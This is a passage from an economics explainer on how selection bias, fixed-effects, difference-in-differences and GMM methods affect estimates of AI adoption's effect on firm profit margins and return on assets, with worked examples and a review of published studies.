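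The table shows three firms that adopt AI at the start of year 3. AI has no effect on any of them, and other firms have an ROA of 8% throughout.

| Reason for adopting | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Gap to other firms in year 3 | Change from years 1–2 to years 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better management | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | +3 points | 0 |
| Windfall in year 2 paid for AI | 8% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 8% | +2 points | −2 points |
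| Expected higher demand from year 4 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 0 | +3 points |

For the well-managed firm, a comparison with other firms in the same year is misleading, but a comparison with its own past is not. For the firm that had a windfall, the two methods give opposite errors. It looks better than other firms in year 3, but it appears to decline after adopting AI because its profit returns to normal. For the firm that expected higher demand, the comparison with its own past is the misleading one.

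Babina and colleagues examined whether AI investment between 2010 and 2015 predicted a firm's growth between 2015 and 2020, and found that it did. The later growth cannot have caused the earlier investment, but managers who expected rapid growth after 2015 could have invested in AI in anticipation of it.

Babina and colleagues also controlled for growth in the previous decade and for Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. Because share prices reflect investors' expectations, a high Tobin's q suggests that investors expect growth. The estimated effects of AI were robust to these controls, so anticipation is less likely to be the main explanation for the results, at least for expectations that investors shared. But managers may know about a large contract or new product before investors do. These tests also concern growth, so they do not show how much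 anticipation affects estimates for ROA.

A correlation between AI use and firm performance is harder to interpret when both are measured over the same period. *Firm Data on AI* found that UK firms with faster productivity growth in 2025 were more likely to use AI. AI might have raised their productivity, or they might have adopted it because they were already improving. A change of leadership could also have caused both the adoption and the faster growth.

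Firms may also adopt AI sooner when they expect it to be useful to them. A bank with millions of digitised loan records, for example, may have more to gain than a builder with few records. In that case, even a correct estimate of the effect on adopters would exaggerate what other firms would gain. If AI raises ROA by two percentage points at the half of firms that adopt it but would do nothing for the rest, the average effect across all firms would be one point.

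### When the bias runs the other way

So far, selection has mostly made AI look better than it is. The direction of the bias depends on whether a trait makes adoption more or less likely and whether it raises or lowers the outcome. If a trait makes adoption more likely but lowers profit, a simple comparison will understate the effect of AI.

Financial trouble could be such a trait, because struggling firms may adopt AI to cut costs. Suppose that 60 of the 100 weak firms in the earlier example adopt AI, but only 20 of the good firms do. If AI had no effect, adopters would have an average ROA of 5.5% and non-adopters 8.0%. If AI raised each adopter's ROA by 2.5 points, both averages would be 8.0%, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that AI had no effect on profitability.

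Poor growth prospects could have a similar effect on estimates of growth, because a firm with few good opportunities in its existing business gives up less when it moves money and staff to an experiment. Babina and colleagues re-estimated the effect of AI investment on growth using only the part of that investment that they could attribute to a firm's access to AI graduates. The new estimates were about 50% larger than the ordinary ones, and Babina and colleagues suggest poor growth prospects as one reason. Errors in measuring AI investment could also explain the gap, since they tend to shrink ordinary estimates. The gap is not statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

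Omitting the same firm trait can bias AI's estimated effect downward for one outcome and upward for another. In Babina and colleagues' sample, larger firms invested more in AI, but initial sales had a negative coefficient in the growth regression. Controlling for initial sales therefore increased the estimated effect of AI on growth. If larger firms also have higher ROA, a profitability study of the same firms that omitted size would overstate AI's effect.

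Rice and Guerrini's work shows how much selection can matter. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they compared all firms and estimated that employment growth fell by 0.2 percentage points a year after adoption, which was not statistically significant. The estimated fall was 1.1 points when they matched each adopter with a similar non-adopter. They conclude that adopters' stronger growth before adoption had hidden the decline.

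But part of the change may have another cause. The matched sample excludes firms that adopted before 2020, and the estimated fall was larger among recent adopters. Matching also accounts only for traits that researchers can measure. In the same version, Rice and Guerrini found no significant change in profit margins in the matched samples.

They describe the direction of the bias as unambiguous because adopters were growing faster before adopting AI. That argument holds for the growth they could observe. But they acknowledge that some firms may have adopted AI in response to falling demand, as part of wider cost-cutting. Employment at these firms would have fallen even without AI, so including them would make AI's effect on employment look too negative. If both kinds of firm are in the sample, the overall bias depends on how many of each there are and how strongly their circumstances affect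 the outcome.

Researchers therefore have to argue whether the bias is upward or downward for each outcome, period and type of AI. When AI required a team of specialists, struggling firms could seldom afford it. A subscription to an outside model costs much less to start, so cost-cutting firms may make up a larger share of recent adopters. If so, selection could inflate the apparent effect of AI on profit in data from the 2010s, but inflate it less, or even reduce it, in data from the 2020s.

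## What can following the same firms over time correct?

A panel lets researchers compare a firm with its own past. This corrects well for lasting differences between firms, such as management quality, but much less well for changes that happen around the time of adoption.

### The fixed-effects regression

The standard regression is

ROA_it = α_i + δ_t + βA_it + ε_it

where i is the firm and t the year. The firm fixed effect α_i, each firm's own intercept, absorbs everything about the firm that stays constant, such as its location, its founding history and any lasting advantage in management. The year fixed effect δ_t absorbs whatever affects all firms equally in a given year, such as a recession. As before, A_it is 1 for firms that use AI and 0 for others. Every other influence on ROA is in ε_it.

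The coefficient β comes from firms that start or stop using AI during the panel. The regression compares the change in their ROA with the change at other firms over the same years. In the earlier example of good and weak firms, firm fixed effects would remove the false gain of 2.5 points, because no firm's ROA changed when it adopted AI.

Yu and colleagues use profit margin as the outcome and replace A_it with a separate indicator for each adoption score from 2 to 5. They warn that management quality and culture can change over time, in which case both remain in ε_it.

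For β to be unbiased, a firm's shocks in any year must be unrelated to its adoption in every year, including later ones. Economists call this assumption strict exogeneity. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, points out that it rules out any response of adoption to past outcomes. The assumption fails, for example, if firms use profit from a good year to pay for AI.

### Lags and sector-by-year effects

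Many researchers replace A_it with A_i,t−1, the firm's adoption in the previous year. This year's profit cannot have paid for last year's AI, so the lag removes the most direct form of reverse causality. Yu and colleagues use a lagged regression as a robustness check but identify two problems it does not solve.

One problem is that shocks persist. Suppose a large contract raises a firm's ROA by 3 points in year 3 and pays for an AI system that same year. If 60% of the boost remains each year, ROA is still 1.8 points higher in year 4. A researcher who relates ROA in year 4 to adoption in year 3 would attribute those 1.8 points to AI.

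The other problem is that firms look ahead. The firm in the earlier example adopted AI at the start of year 3 because it expected higher demand. Its ROA was 8% for the first three years and 11% for the next two. If other firms' ROA stays constant, the ordinary fixed-effects estimate is 2 percentage points, the difference between the firm's average ROA before and after adoption. With a one-year lag, the estimate rises to 3 points, although AI had no effect.

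Researchers can also replace the year effects with sector-by-year effects, a separate intercept for each sector in each year. These remove shocks common to a sector, such as a software boom that raises both profits and AI adoption. They also remove any effect AI has on the whole sector. If competition among adopters lowers every software firm's margin, for example, a comparison within the sector will not show it.

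### A new chief executive

None of these corrections removes a firm-specific change that happens around the time of adoption. Suppose a new chief executive arrives at the start of year 3, raises ROA by 2 points over three years and introduces AI in year 4. Suppose also that AI has no effect on ROA and that other firms' ROA stays constant.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
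|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ROA | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The firm's average ROA is 8.2% before adoption and 9.8% after, so the fixed-effects estimate is 1.6 points. Four-fifths of the improvement due to the chief executive therefore appears to come from AI. This happens because the firm effect removes only the constant part of management quality, and here management quality changed.

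Lagging adoption by a year moves year 4 into the "before" group and reduces the estimate only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. Adding sector-by-year effects leaves the estimate at 1.6, because they remove only changes shared across the sector, and the firm's competitors did not change chief executive.

### Difference-in-differences

With two groups and two periods, the fixed-effects regression gives the same estimate as a calculation called difference-in-differences. If adopters' average ROA rises from 9% to 11% while non-adopters' rises from 7% to 8%, the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point.

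This equals the average effect on adopters if two assumptions hold. The first, parallel trends, is that the average ROA of both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The second, no anticipation, is that AI has no effect on a firm's ROA before the firm adopts it. A firm that hires engineers and cleans its data a year before adopting would violate the second assumption, because these costs reduce its ROA before adoption.

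Under the parallel trends assumption, adopters can be more profitable than other firms, as long as the gap would have stayed constant if they hadn't adopted AI. Researchers can't test this assumption directly because they can't observe what adopters would have earned without AI. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, note that it may not hold when people choose the treatment for reasons related to the outcome.

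How plausible it is depends on what managers know and act on. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, worked out what parallel trends requires in several cases. Applied to AI and ROA, their results are:

| Managers may base adoption on | What parallel trends then requires |
|---|---|
| Lasting traits of the firm | Firms with different traits would have had the same average change in ROA without AI |
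| Past shocks to profit as well | Past shocks do not predict later changes in ROA, so a lucky year's gain does not fade on average |
| Anything, including future profit | Every firm's ROA would have changed by the same amount without AI |

The second requirement is doubtful for ROA because windfalls usually fade. The third is clearly unrealistic. A researcher who uses difference-in-differences therefore needs to explain why firms adopted AI when they did, rather than rely on the fixed effects alone.

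The choice of weights can also change the estimate. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the expansion of Medicaid, US public health insurance for people on low incomes. When every county counts equally, the expansion is estimated to increase adult deaths by 0.1 per 100,000 in the first year. When counties are weighted by population, it is estimated to reduce them by 2.6 per 100,000. The first figure describes the average county and the second the average adult. Similarly, an unweighted ROA regression describes the average firm, while one weighted by assets describes the average dollar of assets.

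### Matching

The parallel-trends assumption is more plausible if the two groups start out similar. Researchers often find similar firms by propensity-score matching. They estimate each firm's probability of adopting AI from its recorded traits, then pair each adopter with a non-adopter that had a similar probability. This is much easier than finding two firms with identical traits.

Rice and Guerrini estimated this probability from 15 measures of size, growth, margins, costs and debt over the eight quarters before adoption. They paired each adopter with the firm closest in probability among those in the same sector and quarter that never adopted, and rejected pairs whose probabilities differed by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. They gave each non-adopter its partner's adoption date so that they could compare both firms before and after the same date. The 1,296 resulting pairs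 cover fewer than half of the adopters, so the estimates may not apply to the rest.

The table shows the gap between adopters and non-adopters in standard deviations.

| Trait before adoption | All firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (log) | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Revenue (log) | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Operating margin | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| EBITDA margin | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Matching almost eliminated the gap in size but slightly widened the gap in profit margins. All the gaps are below 0.10, a common threshold for acceptable balance, and the firm fixed effects in the later regression remove any differences between firms that stay constant over time. Still, good overall balance does not mean that matching made the firms more similar in profitability.

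Matched firms may also have different prospects. The firm with the new chief executive had an ROA of 8.6% just before adoption, and its closest match might be a firm with the same ROA but no prospect of improvement.

### Event studies and flat pre-trends

An event study estimates a separate effect for each year before and after adoption:

ROA_it = α_i + δ_t + Σ β_k × 1(year t is k years after firm i adopts) + ε_it

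The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually omit the year before adoption, k = −1, so each β_k measures the gap between adopters and other firms relative to the gap in that year. The coefficients after adoption show whether the effect grows, fades or follows a J-curve, while the earlier ones show whether the groups were already diverging, which is called a pre-trend.

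For the firm with the new chief executive, the coefficients are −0.6, −0.6 and 0 before adoption, then 0.8, 1.4 and 1.4. The rise before adoption suggests that something other than AI was improving the firm. Flat coefficients before adoption would be more reassuring, but they would not prove that the parallel trends assumption holds.

A test for pre-trends can easily miss a real one. Suppose every adopter had such a chief executive, but the data are noisy enough that each coefficient has a standard error of 0.5 points. A standard 5% test would detect a true gap of 0.6 points only about 22% of the time. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that such tests often have low power and that reporting only the designs that pass can itself distort the estimates.

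The confounding change may also happen at the same time as adoption. If the chief executive had introduced AI on arrival, ROA would have been flat at 8% until adoption and then risen to 8.6%, 9.4% and 10%. This would look like an effect of AI that grows as the firm learns to use it.

Past profit can bias the estimate even when the pre-trend is flat and perfectly measured. Bonhomme shows this with a three-period model, adapted here. Every firm has a normal ROA of 8%, but luck raises or lowers it by one percentage point in some years. AI has no effect on profit, and firms adopt it in year 3 if their total profit over the previous two years was high enough to pay for it.

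| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ROA of adopters | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Average ROA of non-adopters | 7% | 7% | 8% |

Before adoption, adopters' profit is a constant 2 points higher than non-adopters'. In year 3, luck averages out in both groups and the gap disappears, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −2 points. The pre-trend test misses this bias because it checks whether adopters' profit was changing before adoption, while the bias comes from that profit being unusually high.

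Real data also provide evidence of this problem. Ghanem and colleagues re-examined a US job-training programme that researchers had also evaluated with a randomised experiment. Bonhomme reports that the data passed a pre-trend test, yet the difference-in-differences estimates were far from the experimental result.

Researchers can report how much their conclusion depends on the assumption of parallel trends. Roth and colleagues describe one way to do this. Researchers assume that any departure from parallel trends after adoption is no larger than the largest one before it, then report the range of effects consistent with that limit. If the range includes zero, the data do not show that AI changed ROA.

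### When firms adopt at different dates

Firms adopt AI in different years, which creates another problem for the fixed-effects regression. Suppose two firms would each have an ROA of 8% without AI, and that AI raises ROA by 1 percentage point in the first year of use and by 4 in the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early firm, adopts in year 2 | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Late firm, adopts in year 3 | 8% | 8% | 9% |

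The average effect over the three firm-years with AI is 2 points, but the regression gives −0.5, which is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, the early firm gains 1 point and the late firm gains nothing, which correctly gives +1. Between years 2 and 3, the late firm gains 1 point while the early firm, now serving as the control, gains 3. This gives −2, because the regression subtracts the early firm's growing benefit from AI as if it were the normal trend.

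Economists call comparisons with firms that have already adopted "forbidden comparisons". *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) points out that they can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. If profitability follows a J-curve, falling after adoption and then rising, the estimate is too low. Suppose one firm adopts AI in the second year of a three-year panel and another adopts in the third. If AI lowers ROA by 1 point in a firm's first year of use and raises it by 2 points in the second, the average effect across the three firm-years of use is zero, but a regression with firm and year fixed effects gives −2.5 points.

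The problem arises because the effect changes over time. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that if each firm's effect were constant over time, the regression would give a proper weighted average of the effects, even if they differed between firms, but that constant effects are often implausible. For AI, accounting rules alone make them unlikely, since firms expense much of the cost at the start.

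Including firms that never adopt AI reduces the problem because they provide valid comparisons. If eight such firms with a constant ROA joined the two in the example, the estimate would rise from −0.5 to 1.6, much closer to the true average of 2. Setting a low threshold for counting a firm as an adopter leaves fewer never-adopters in the sample, which gives forbidden comparisons more weight in the estimate.

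A stacked design removes forbidden comparisons by splitting the panel into smaller studies. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) used this design to study patents at 2,600 US firms, 518 of which adopted AI. They grouped adopters into cohorts by year of adoption and compared each cohort with firms that had not yet adopted, over a window from five years before adoption to five years after. They combined the cohorts in one regression with separate firm and year effects for each cohort. If a control firm adopts AI within the window, a researcher must also drop its later years to avoid forbidden comparisons.

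The Sun–Abraham estimator, from *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), applies a similar approach to event studies. It estimates a separate effect for each cohort in each year relative to adoption, typically by comparing the cohort with firms that never adopt. It then averages the effects for each of those years, weighting each cohort by its share of the adopters observed in that year. With the eight never-adopters as the comparison group, it gives the correct effects of 1 point in the first year and 4 in the second.

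An ordinary event study also separates early effects from later ones, but it assumes that effects follow the same pattern in every cohort. Roth and colleagues explain that if they don't, effects from one year can contaminate the coefficient for another. The coefficients before adoption can then differ from zero even when parallel trends holds, so the usual pre-trend test becomes unreliable. AI cohorts probably do differ in this way, because the technology has changed so much.

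These estimators discard some comparisons, so their estimates are usually less precise, as *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) notes. Only early adopters have been using AI long enough to show its long-run effects. In a panel ending in 2025, an estimate for the eighth year after adoption must come from firms that adopted by 2017, before generative AI. The estimators also don't correct for selection. If every adopter had a new chief executive, they would weight the effects properly, but those effects would still include any change in profit due to the new executive.

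### Last year's profit as a control

Many ROA studies also control for the previous year's ROA, because profits persist and past profit may lead to adoption:

ROA_it = α_i + δ_t + ρROA_i,t−1 + βA_it + ε_it

Here ρ measures how much of last year's ROA carries over into this year. Controlling for last year's ROA in a regression with firm fixed effects creates Nickell bias, named after the economist Stephen Nickell. To remove α_i, the regression subtracts each firm's average ROA from its ROA in each year. That average includes the current year's ROA and therefore the current shock. After the subtraction, last year's ROA is negatively correlated with this year's shock, and the estimate of ρ is too low.

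In a simple model with no other variables, Bonhomme gives the bias as approximately −(1 + ρ)/T, where T is the number of years. If the true ρ is 0.5, the estimate will be about 0.2 with five years of data and 0.35 with ten, however many firms the panel includes.

The error in ρ also biases β if AI use is correlated with last year's ROA. Suppose that within firms, last year's ROA is on average 1 point higher in years with AI than in years without it. If the regression understates ρ by 0.3, it will overstate the effect of AI by about 0.3 points, even if adoption does not respond to past profit.

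Leaving out last year's ROA is not necessarily safer. Klosin (2024), in *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators*, shows that when past outcomes affect current ones, omitting them biases a fixed-effects estimate even if the treatment is random. In all her simulations, this bias was larger than the Nickell bias that comes from including them. She recommends including past outcomes and then correcting for the Nickell bias.

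A common correction is the generalised method of moments (GMM), in the version by the economists Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond. It first subtracts each year's equation from the next, which eliminates α_i:

ΔROA_it = ρΔROA_i,t−1 + βΔA_it + Δδ_t + Δε_it

where Δ means the change from the previous year. The change in last year's ROA is still correlated with the error, since both contain last year's shock. The method therefore uses ROA from two or more years ago as an instrument, a variable that predicts this change but is unrelated to the error. It can use earlier values of adoption in the same way.

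This requires that each year's shock to profit be unrelated to past ROA and to adoption in that year and earlier years. Unlike ordinary fixed effects, it allows adoption to respond to past profit. But the shocks must not persist from one year to the next, and managers must not act on information about future profit that past ROA and adoption do not reveal. These conditions fail if, for example, a new chief executive raises profit over several years and introduces AI during that time.

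The instruments can also be weak. If ROA is very persistent, its level two years ago is a poor predictor of its subsequent change. A longer panel supplies more instruments, but using too many can create a new bias. With ten years of data, Bonhomme's formula of T(T − 1)/2 gives 45 instruments for a single variable. In Klosin's application to temperature and economic growth, changing the instruments reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

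System GMM, a popular extension, adds instruments by assuming that each variable's correlation with the firm effect α_i stays constant over time. This is hard to defend for AI adoption. Adoption is unrelated to firm quality when no firm uses AI, but becomes correlated with it once good firms start adopting sooner than weak ones. Past changes in adoption are then also correlated with firm quality, so they are not valid instruments.

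### Controlling for what AI changes

ROA studies often also control for current headcount and R&D spending, but AI may change both. If it does, they are "bad controls", the economists' term for control variables that the treatment affects. Yu and colleagues found that headcount moves with adoption, and Acharya and colleagues found that adopters increased R&D.

Suppose AI raises ROA by 2 percentage points, 1.5 of which come from needing fewer employees. A researcher who controls for current headcount compares adopters with non-adopters of the same size, and finds an effect of only about 0.5 points. Non-adopters that cut just as many jobs may also have done so because their sales were falling, which would make AI look better than it is.

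Controlling for R&D can also inflate the estimate. Suppose AI adds 2 points to ROA before R&D costs, but making the system work requires extra R&D that lowers ROA by 1.2 points. The net gain is 0.8 points. Holding R&D constant leaves out that cost and gives an estimate of 2 points.

The usual remedy is to control only for values from before adoption, as Rice and Guerrini's matching does, but this can also bias the estimate. In one simulation in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Treatment Effects in Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2026), a trait that raises the outcome grows faster among early adopters for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Estimators that use only the trait's starting value attribute part of that growth to the treatment. A researcher therefore has to decide whether a firm's R&D grew because of AI or would have grown anyway, because the regression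 cannot show which.

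## What do panels of listed firms find about profits?

Some panel studies of listed firms find higher margins or returns after AI adoption and others find lower ones, while the largest matched comparison finds no clear change on average. Nearly all of these studies rely on fixed effects, so a new management team or a surge in demand around the time of adoption could bias their results.

### Net margins in the S&P 500

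Yu and colleagues estimated how a firm's net margin changes as it moves up their five-point scale of AI adoption. The table gives their estimates for firms outside the technology sector, in percentage points relative to a score of 1 (no evidence of adoption). Standard errors are in brackets.

| Score | No fixed effects | Firm and year effects | Firm and sector-by-year effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (exploring AI) | −0.5 (1.5) | −1.7 (1.6) | −1.6 (1.6) |
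| 3 (pilot stage) | −2.4 (1.0) | −2.7 (1.3) | −1.7 (1.4) |
| 4 (used in production) | +2.7 (2.6) | +2.4 (2.8) | +3.2 (2.9) |
| 5 (deeply integrated) | −2.9 (3.8) | +12.6 (4.2) | +15.0 (4.5) |

With firm and year effects, margins are 2.7 points lower at the pilot stage and 12.6 points higher at deep integration, and both estimates are statistically significant. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a J-curve, in which firms pay for data, software and reorganisation before they benefit. But their curve plots margins against stages of adoption, not years since adoption, and many of the firms that reached the pilot stage never reached deep integration.

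Controlling for sector-by-year effects reduces the estimated dip at the pilot stage to 1.7 points, which is no longer significant, so sector-wide changes may explain part of the dip. The estimate for deep integration rises to 15.0 points and remains significant.

This gain is surprisingly large, since the average net margin in the sample is 12% and an extra 12.6 points would roughly double it. Firms that score 4 already use AI in production, yet their estimated gain is only 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance. Without fixed effects, deeply integrated firms have slightly lower margins than non-adopters. The gain therefore comes from changes over time at the few firms that moved into or out of the top score.

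For technology firms, the estimates at the top score are 5.0 points with year effects and 2.6 with sector-by-year effects. Yu and colleagues describe both as significant, but the second appears not to be, judging by their published standard errors. With sector-by-year effects, the estimates for technology and other firms are almost independent, so the squared standard error of the difference between them is roughly the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error is 6.4 points for the difference and 4.5 for the non-technology estimate. The standard error for technology firms is therefore √(6.4² − 4.5²), or about 4.6 points, which is much larger than the estimate of 2.6.

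Productivity does not show a similar gain. With firm and year effects, revenue per employee at non-technology firms is about 4% lower at scores 2 and 3 than at score 1, and at score 5 it is almost the same as at score 1. Higher prices or a smaller workforce would normally raise revenue per employee, so if AI added 12.6 points to margins, most of the gain would have to come from lower pay or lower non-labour costs.

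Kazakis (2025), in *Conditional Gains*, also found no average gain in efficiency associated with a firm having a larger share of workers with AI skills. Because he measured efficiency rather than profit, his result neither supports nor contradicts the estimates for margins.

### How much depends on a few firms

Yu and colleagues consider the 19 non-technology firms at the most advanced stage too few for a meaningful comparison of average margins. The regression estimate of 12.6 points depends on largely the same firms.

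Some of the 19 could be considered technology firms. In Yu and colleagues' list of scores, 19 firms outside the software, hardware and semiconductor industries scored 5 in 2025, including Amazon, Tesla, Alphabet and Meta. Yu and colleagues say they moved Amazon and Tesla to the technology sector, but their count of 19 matches the list only if all four are classified as non-technology firms. It is unclear which classification the regressions use.

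Excluding those four, 24 non-technology firms scored 5 in at least one year between 2016 and 2025, for a total of 44 firm-years. Half of them did so only once. The group includes the payroll company ADP, the card network Mastercard, the freight broker C.H. Robinson and the vaccine maker Moderna.

Moderna could account for the entire result. In Yu and colleagues' data, the lowest margin at score 3 is −854% and the highest at score 5 is 66%. Both match Moderna's accounts, which show a loss of $514 million on revenue of $60 million in 2019 and, after it began selling its COVID-19 vaccine, a profit of $12.2 billion on revenue of $18.5 billion in 2021. AI may have helped Moderna develop the vaccine, but the pandemic created the demand for it.

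The next table combines Yu and colleagues' scores with net margins from Moderna's accounts.

| Year | AI score | Net margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | −285% |
| 2019 | 3 | −854% |
| 2020 | 3 | −93% |
| 2021 | 5 | 66% |
| 2022 | 4 | 43% |
| 2023 | 5 | −69% |
| 2024 | 5 | −110% |
| 2025 | 5 | −145% |

Moderna's average margin was about −65% in the four years it scored 5, the top score, and −297% in the other years, a gap of 233 percentage points. It lost money in three of its four top-score years, but the change in its margin still counts as a huge improvement because its earlier losses were so large relative to revenue.

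A regression with firm fixed effects in effect takes a weighted average of these gaps across firms. Each firm's weight is T × p × (1 − p), where T is its number of years in the data and p is the share of those years at score 5. Moderna's weight is 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, or about 6% of the total of about 32 for all 24 firms, so its 233-point gap contributes roughly 15 points to the average. Adding Amazon, Tesla and Meta to the group would lower that contribution to about 12 points. Adding Alphabet would make no difference because it scored 5 every year.

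This calculation is rough because it ignores the year effects and the other scores. Still, Moderna's contribution of 12 to 15 points is about as large as the whole estimate, which suggests that the average change at the other firms was close to zero. Moderna probably also deepens the dip at the pilot stage, since it scored 3 during its two worst years.

Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in their results for Tobin's q. Deep integration at non-technology firms seemed to go with a much lower market valuation, but they traced most of this to two firms, Align Technology and Paycom, whose share prices had fallen for other reasons. Excluding these two firms shrank the estimate from about −23% to −13% with year effects, and from −13% to −3% with sector-by-year effects. The published results for margins don't include this check.

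Researchers could re-estimate the margin regression without Moderna or with extreme values capped. They could also use return on assets (ROA), which is less sensitive to very low revenue. Moderna's 2019 loss was more than eight times its revenue but about a third of its assets.

Even if the result survived these checks, it would not show that AI raised profits. Yu and colleagues warn that, because of endogeneity, their coefficients "should not be interpreted as causal effects". They also suggest that the non-technology firms expecting the largest benefits may adopt AI most aggressively. In that case, the estimate would overstate what a typical firm could gain.

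### Matched adopters worldwide

Rice and Guerrini compare 1,296 adopters with similar non-adopters, drawn from a panel of 13,331 listed firms worldwide, so their estimates depend less on any single firm. They measure profitability by EBITDA margin, and the table shows how it changed after adoption relative to the matched non-adopters.

| Method | Change in EBITDA margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
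| Ordinary fixed effects, one match per adopter | −2.3 points | 1.5 |
| Ordinary fixed effects, up to five matches | −1.9 points | 1.4 |
| Sun–Abraham, one match | +0.6 points | 1.0 |
| Sun–Abraham, up to five matches | +0.8 points | 1.0 |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero, and their sign depends on the method. The Sun–Abraham estimates average the effects over the quarter of adoption and the next 12 quarters. The ordinary estimates also cover later quarters and can include forbidden comparisons. Either difference could explain the change of sign.

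The results do not rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the Sun–Abraham estimate with one match runs from about −1.3 to +2.6 percentage points. For a firm with an EBITDA margin of 15%, the data are consistent with a margin anywhere from 13.7% to 17.6% after adoption. They are hard to reconcile with an average gain as large as Yu and colleagues' 12.6 points, although EBITDA margin and net margin are different measures and most of Rice and Guerrini's adopters may not have integrated AI deeply.

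Rice and Guerrini then split the data at the fourth quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the Sun–Abraham estimates in percentage points for each period, with standard errors in brackets. The first three outcomes are annual growth rates.

| Outcome | Before Q4 2022 | From Q4 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.3 (0.4) | −0.7 (0.3) |
| Revenue growth | −1.8 (0.7) | +0.7 (0.8) |
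| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 (0.6) | +1.6 (0.9) |
| EBITDA margin | −0.4 (1.3) | +2.2 (1.2) |

In the later period, adopters' EBITDA margin rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to the matched firms. This is significant only at the 10% level, with a confidence interval from about −0.1 to +4.5 points. The estimate is 2.6 points higher than in the earlier period, but that difference isn't clearly significant either. Its standard error is about 1.7 points if the two estimates are independent.

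The later margin estimate also fails its pre-trend test (p = 0.03), which means adopters' margins were already moving differently from those of the matched firms in the quarters before adoption. The p-value does not indicate the direction of that difference, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The estimates for employment, revenue and revenue per employee pass their tests in both periods, although Rice and Guerrini's later estimate for revenue per employee comes close to failing (p = 0.095).

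The difference between the periods could reflect better technology, such as generative AI, but it could also reflect different adopters or longer experience with AI. Firms that adopted AI before the last quarter of 2018 contribute only to the earlier estimates. For firms that adopted in the last quarter of 2022 or later, results after adoption contribute only to the later estimates. Firms that adopted in between contribute their first quarters of AI use to the earlier estimates and the rest to the later ones.

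Rice and Guerrini suggest that adopters first absorbed the costs of AI and later began to use it in place of workers. They acknowledge that matching cannot account for unobserved restructuring plans that coincide with AI disclosures. If a firm cuts jobs and closes unprofitable divisions as it announces an AI programme, its employment growth would slow and its revenue per employee and EBITDA margin could rise, matching the pattern in the later period, even if the AI had no effect.

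The growth results also vary by type of firm. Over the whole period, revenue growth fell by 2.4 points after adoption at US technology firms, but by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points when Rice and Guerrini excluded those firms. Employment growth fell most at medium-sized firms, by 1.9 points. These differences don't show which firms became more profitable, because growth can slow while margins either rise or fall.

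### Return on assets and return on equity

Studies of ROA and ROE also give conflicting results, and most of them measure AI adoption from the text of annual reports. Kumari and colleagues studied up to 5,832 US firms from 2003 to 2022 and found positive coefficients for both ratios that were highly significant but very small. When the share of AI-related words in a firm's report rises by one standard deviation, or 1.8 percentage points, predicted ROA rises by 0.17 percentage points and ROE by 0.38. ROA in the sample has a standard deviation of 88 percentage points.

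Their list of AI-related terms is very broad, including "decision making", "computing", "response time" and "cost-effective". The average report already contained 774 of these terms in 2003, when few firms used AI, and 1,387 in 2022. Some terms may also be directly connected to profit. A firm that has cut its costs is more likely to describe itself as cost-effective, so its AI score could rise because its profits rose.

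Kumari and colleagues used firm and time effects but no instrument. When they added control variables, the coefficient on AI for return on assets fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.26 to 0.095. Since the controls made such a difference, changes they didn't measure, such as better management, could plausibly account for much of the rest.

The result for ROA also depends on spending on research and development (R&D). Kumari and colleagues allowed the effect of AI to vary with R&D as a percentage of sales. The estimated coefficient was 0.02 and not significant for a firm with no R&D, and it was larger for firms with more R&D. Research may help firms profit from AI, or the word list may identify actual use of AI more accurately at firms that do research.

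Several studies cover mainland Chinese companies with A-shares, which trade in yuan on mainland exchanges. The review *Machine Learning for Quality Control in the Food Industry* describes a study by Liu and colleagues of 194 listed food processors between 2010 and 2021. The researchers dated adoption to the first year in which a firm's annual report contained keywords such as "AI" or "intelligent production line". In a regression with several sets of fixed effects, return on assets (ROA) was significantly higher after adoption, especially at state-owned and capital-intensive firms.

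However, an intelligent production line may contain little AI, and a firm that installs one usually replaces other equipment too. The increase in ROA could therefore come from a wider modernisation of the factory. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the increase to a more skilled workforce and higher total factor productivity, but the wider modernisation could have improved both.

In contrast, preliminary results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues show that AI use had a negative effect on financial performance and a positive one on innovation among A-share firms from 2017 to 2024. They also measured AI use from annual reports. One explanation is that firms pay for new products before they earn anything from them. Another is that firms with falling profits write more about AI to reassure investors. A panel regression with a text-based measure cannot easily distinguish between the two.

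### Can firms invest too much in AI?

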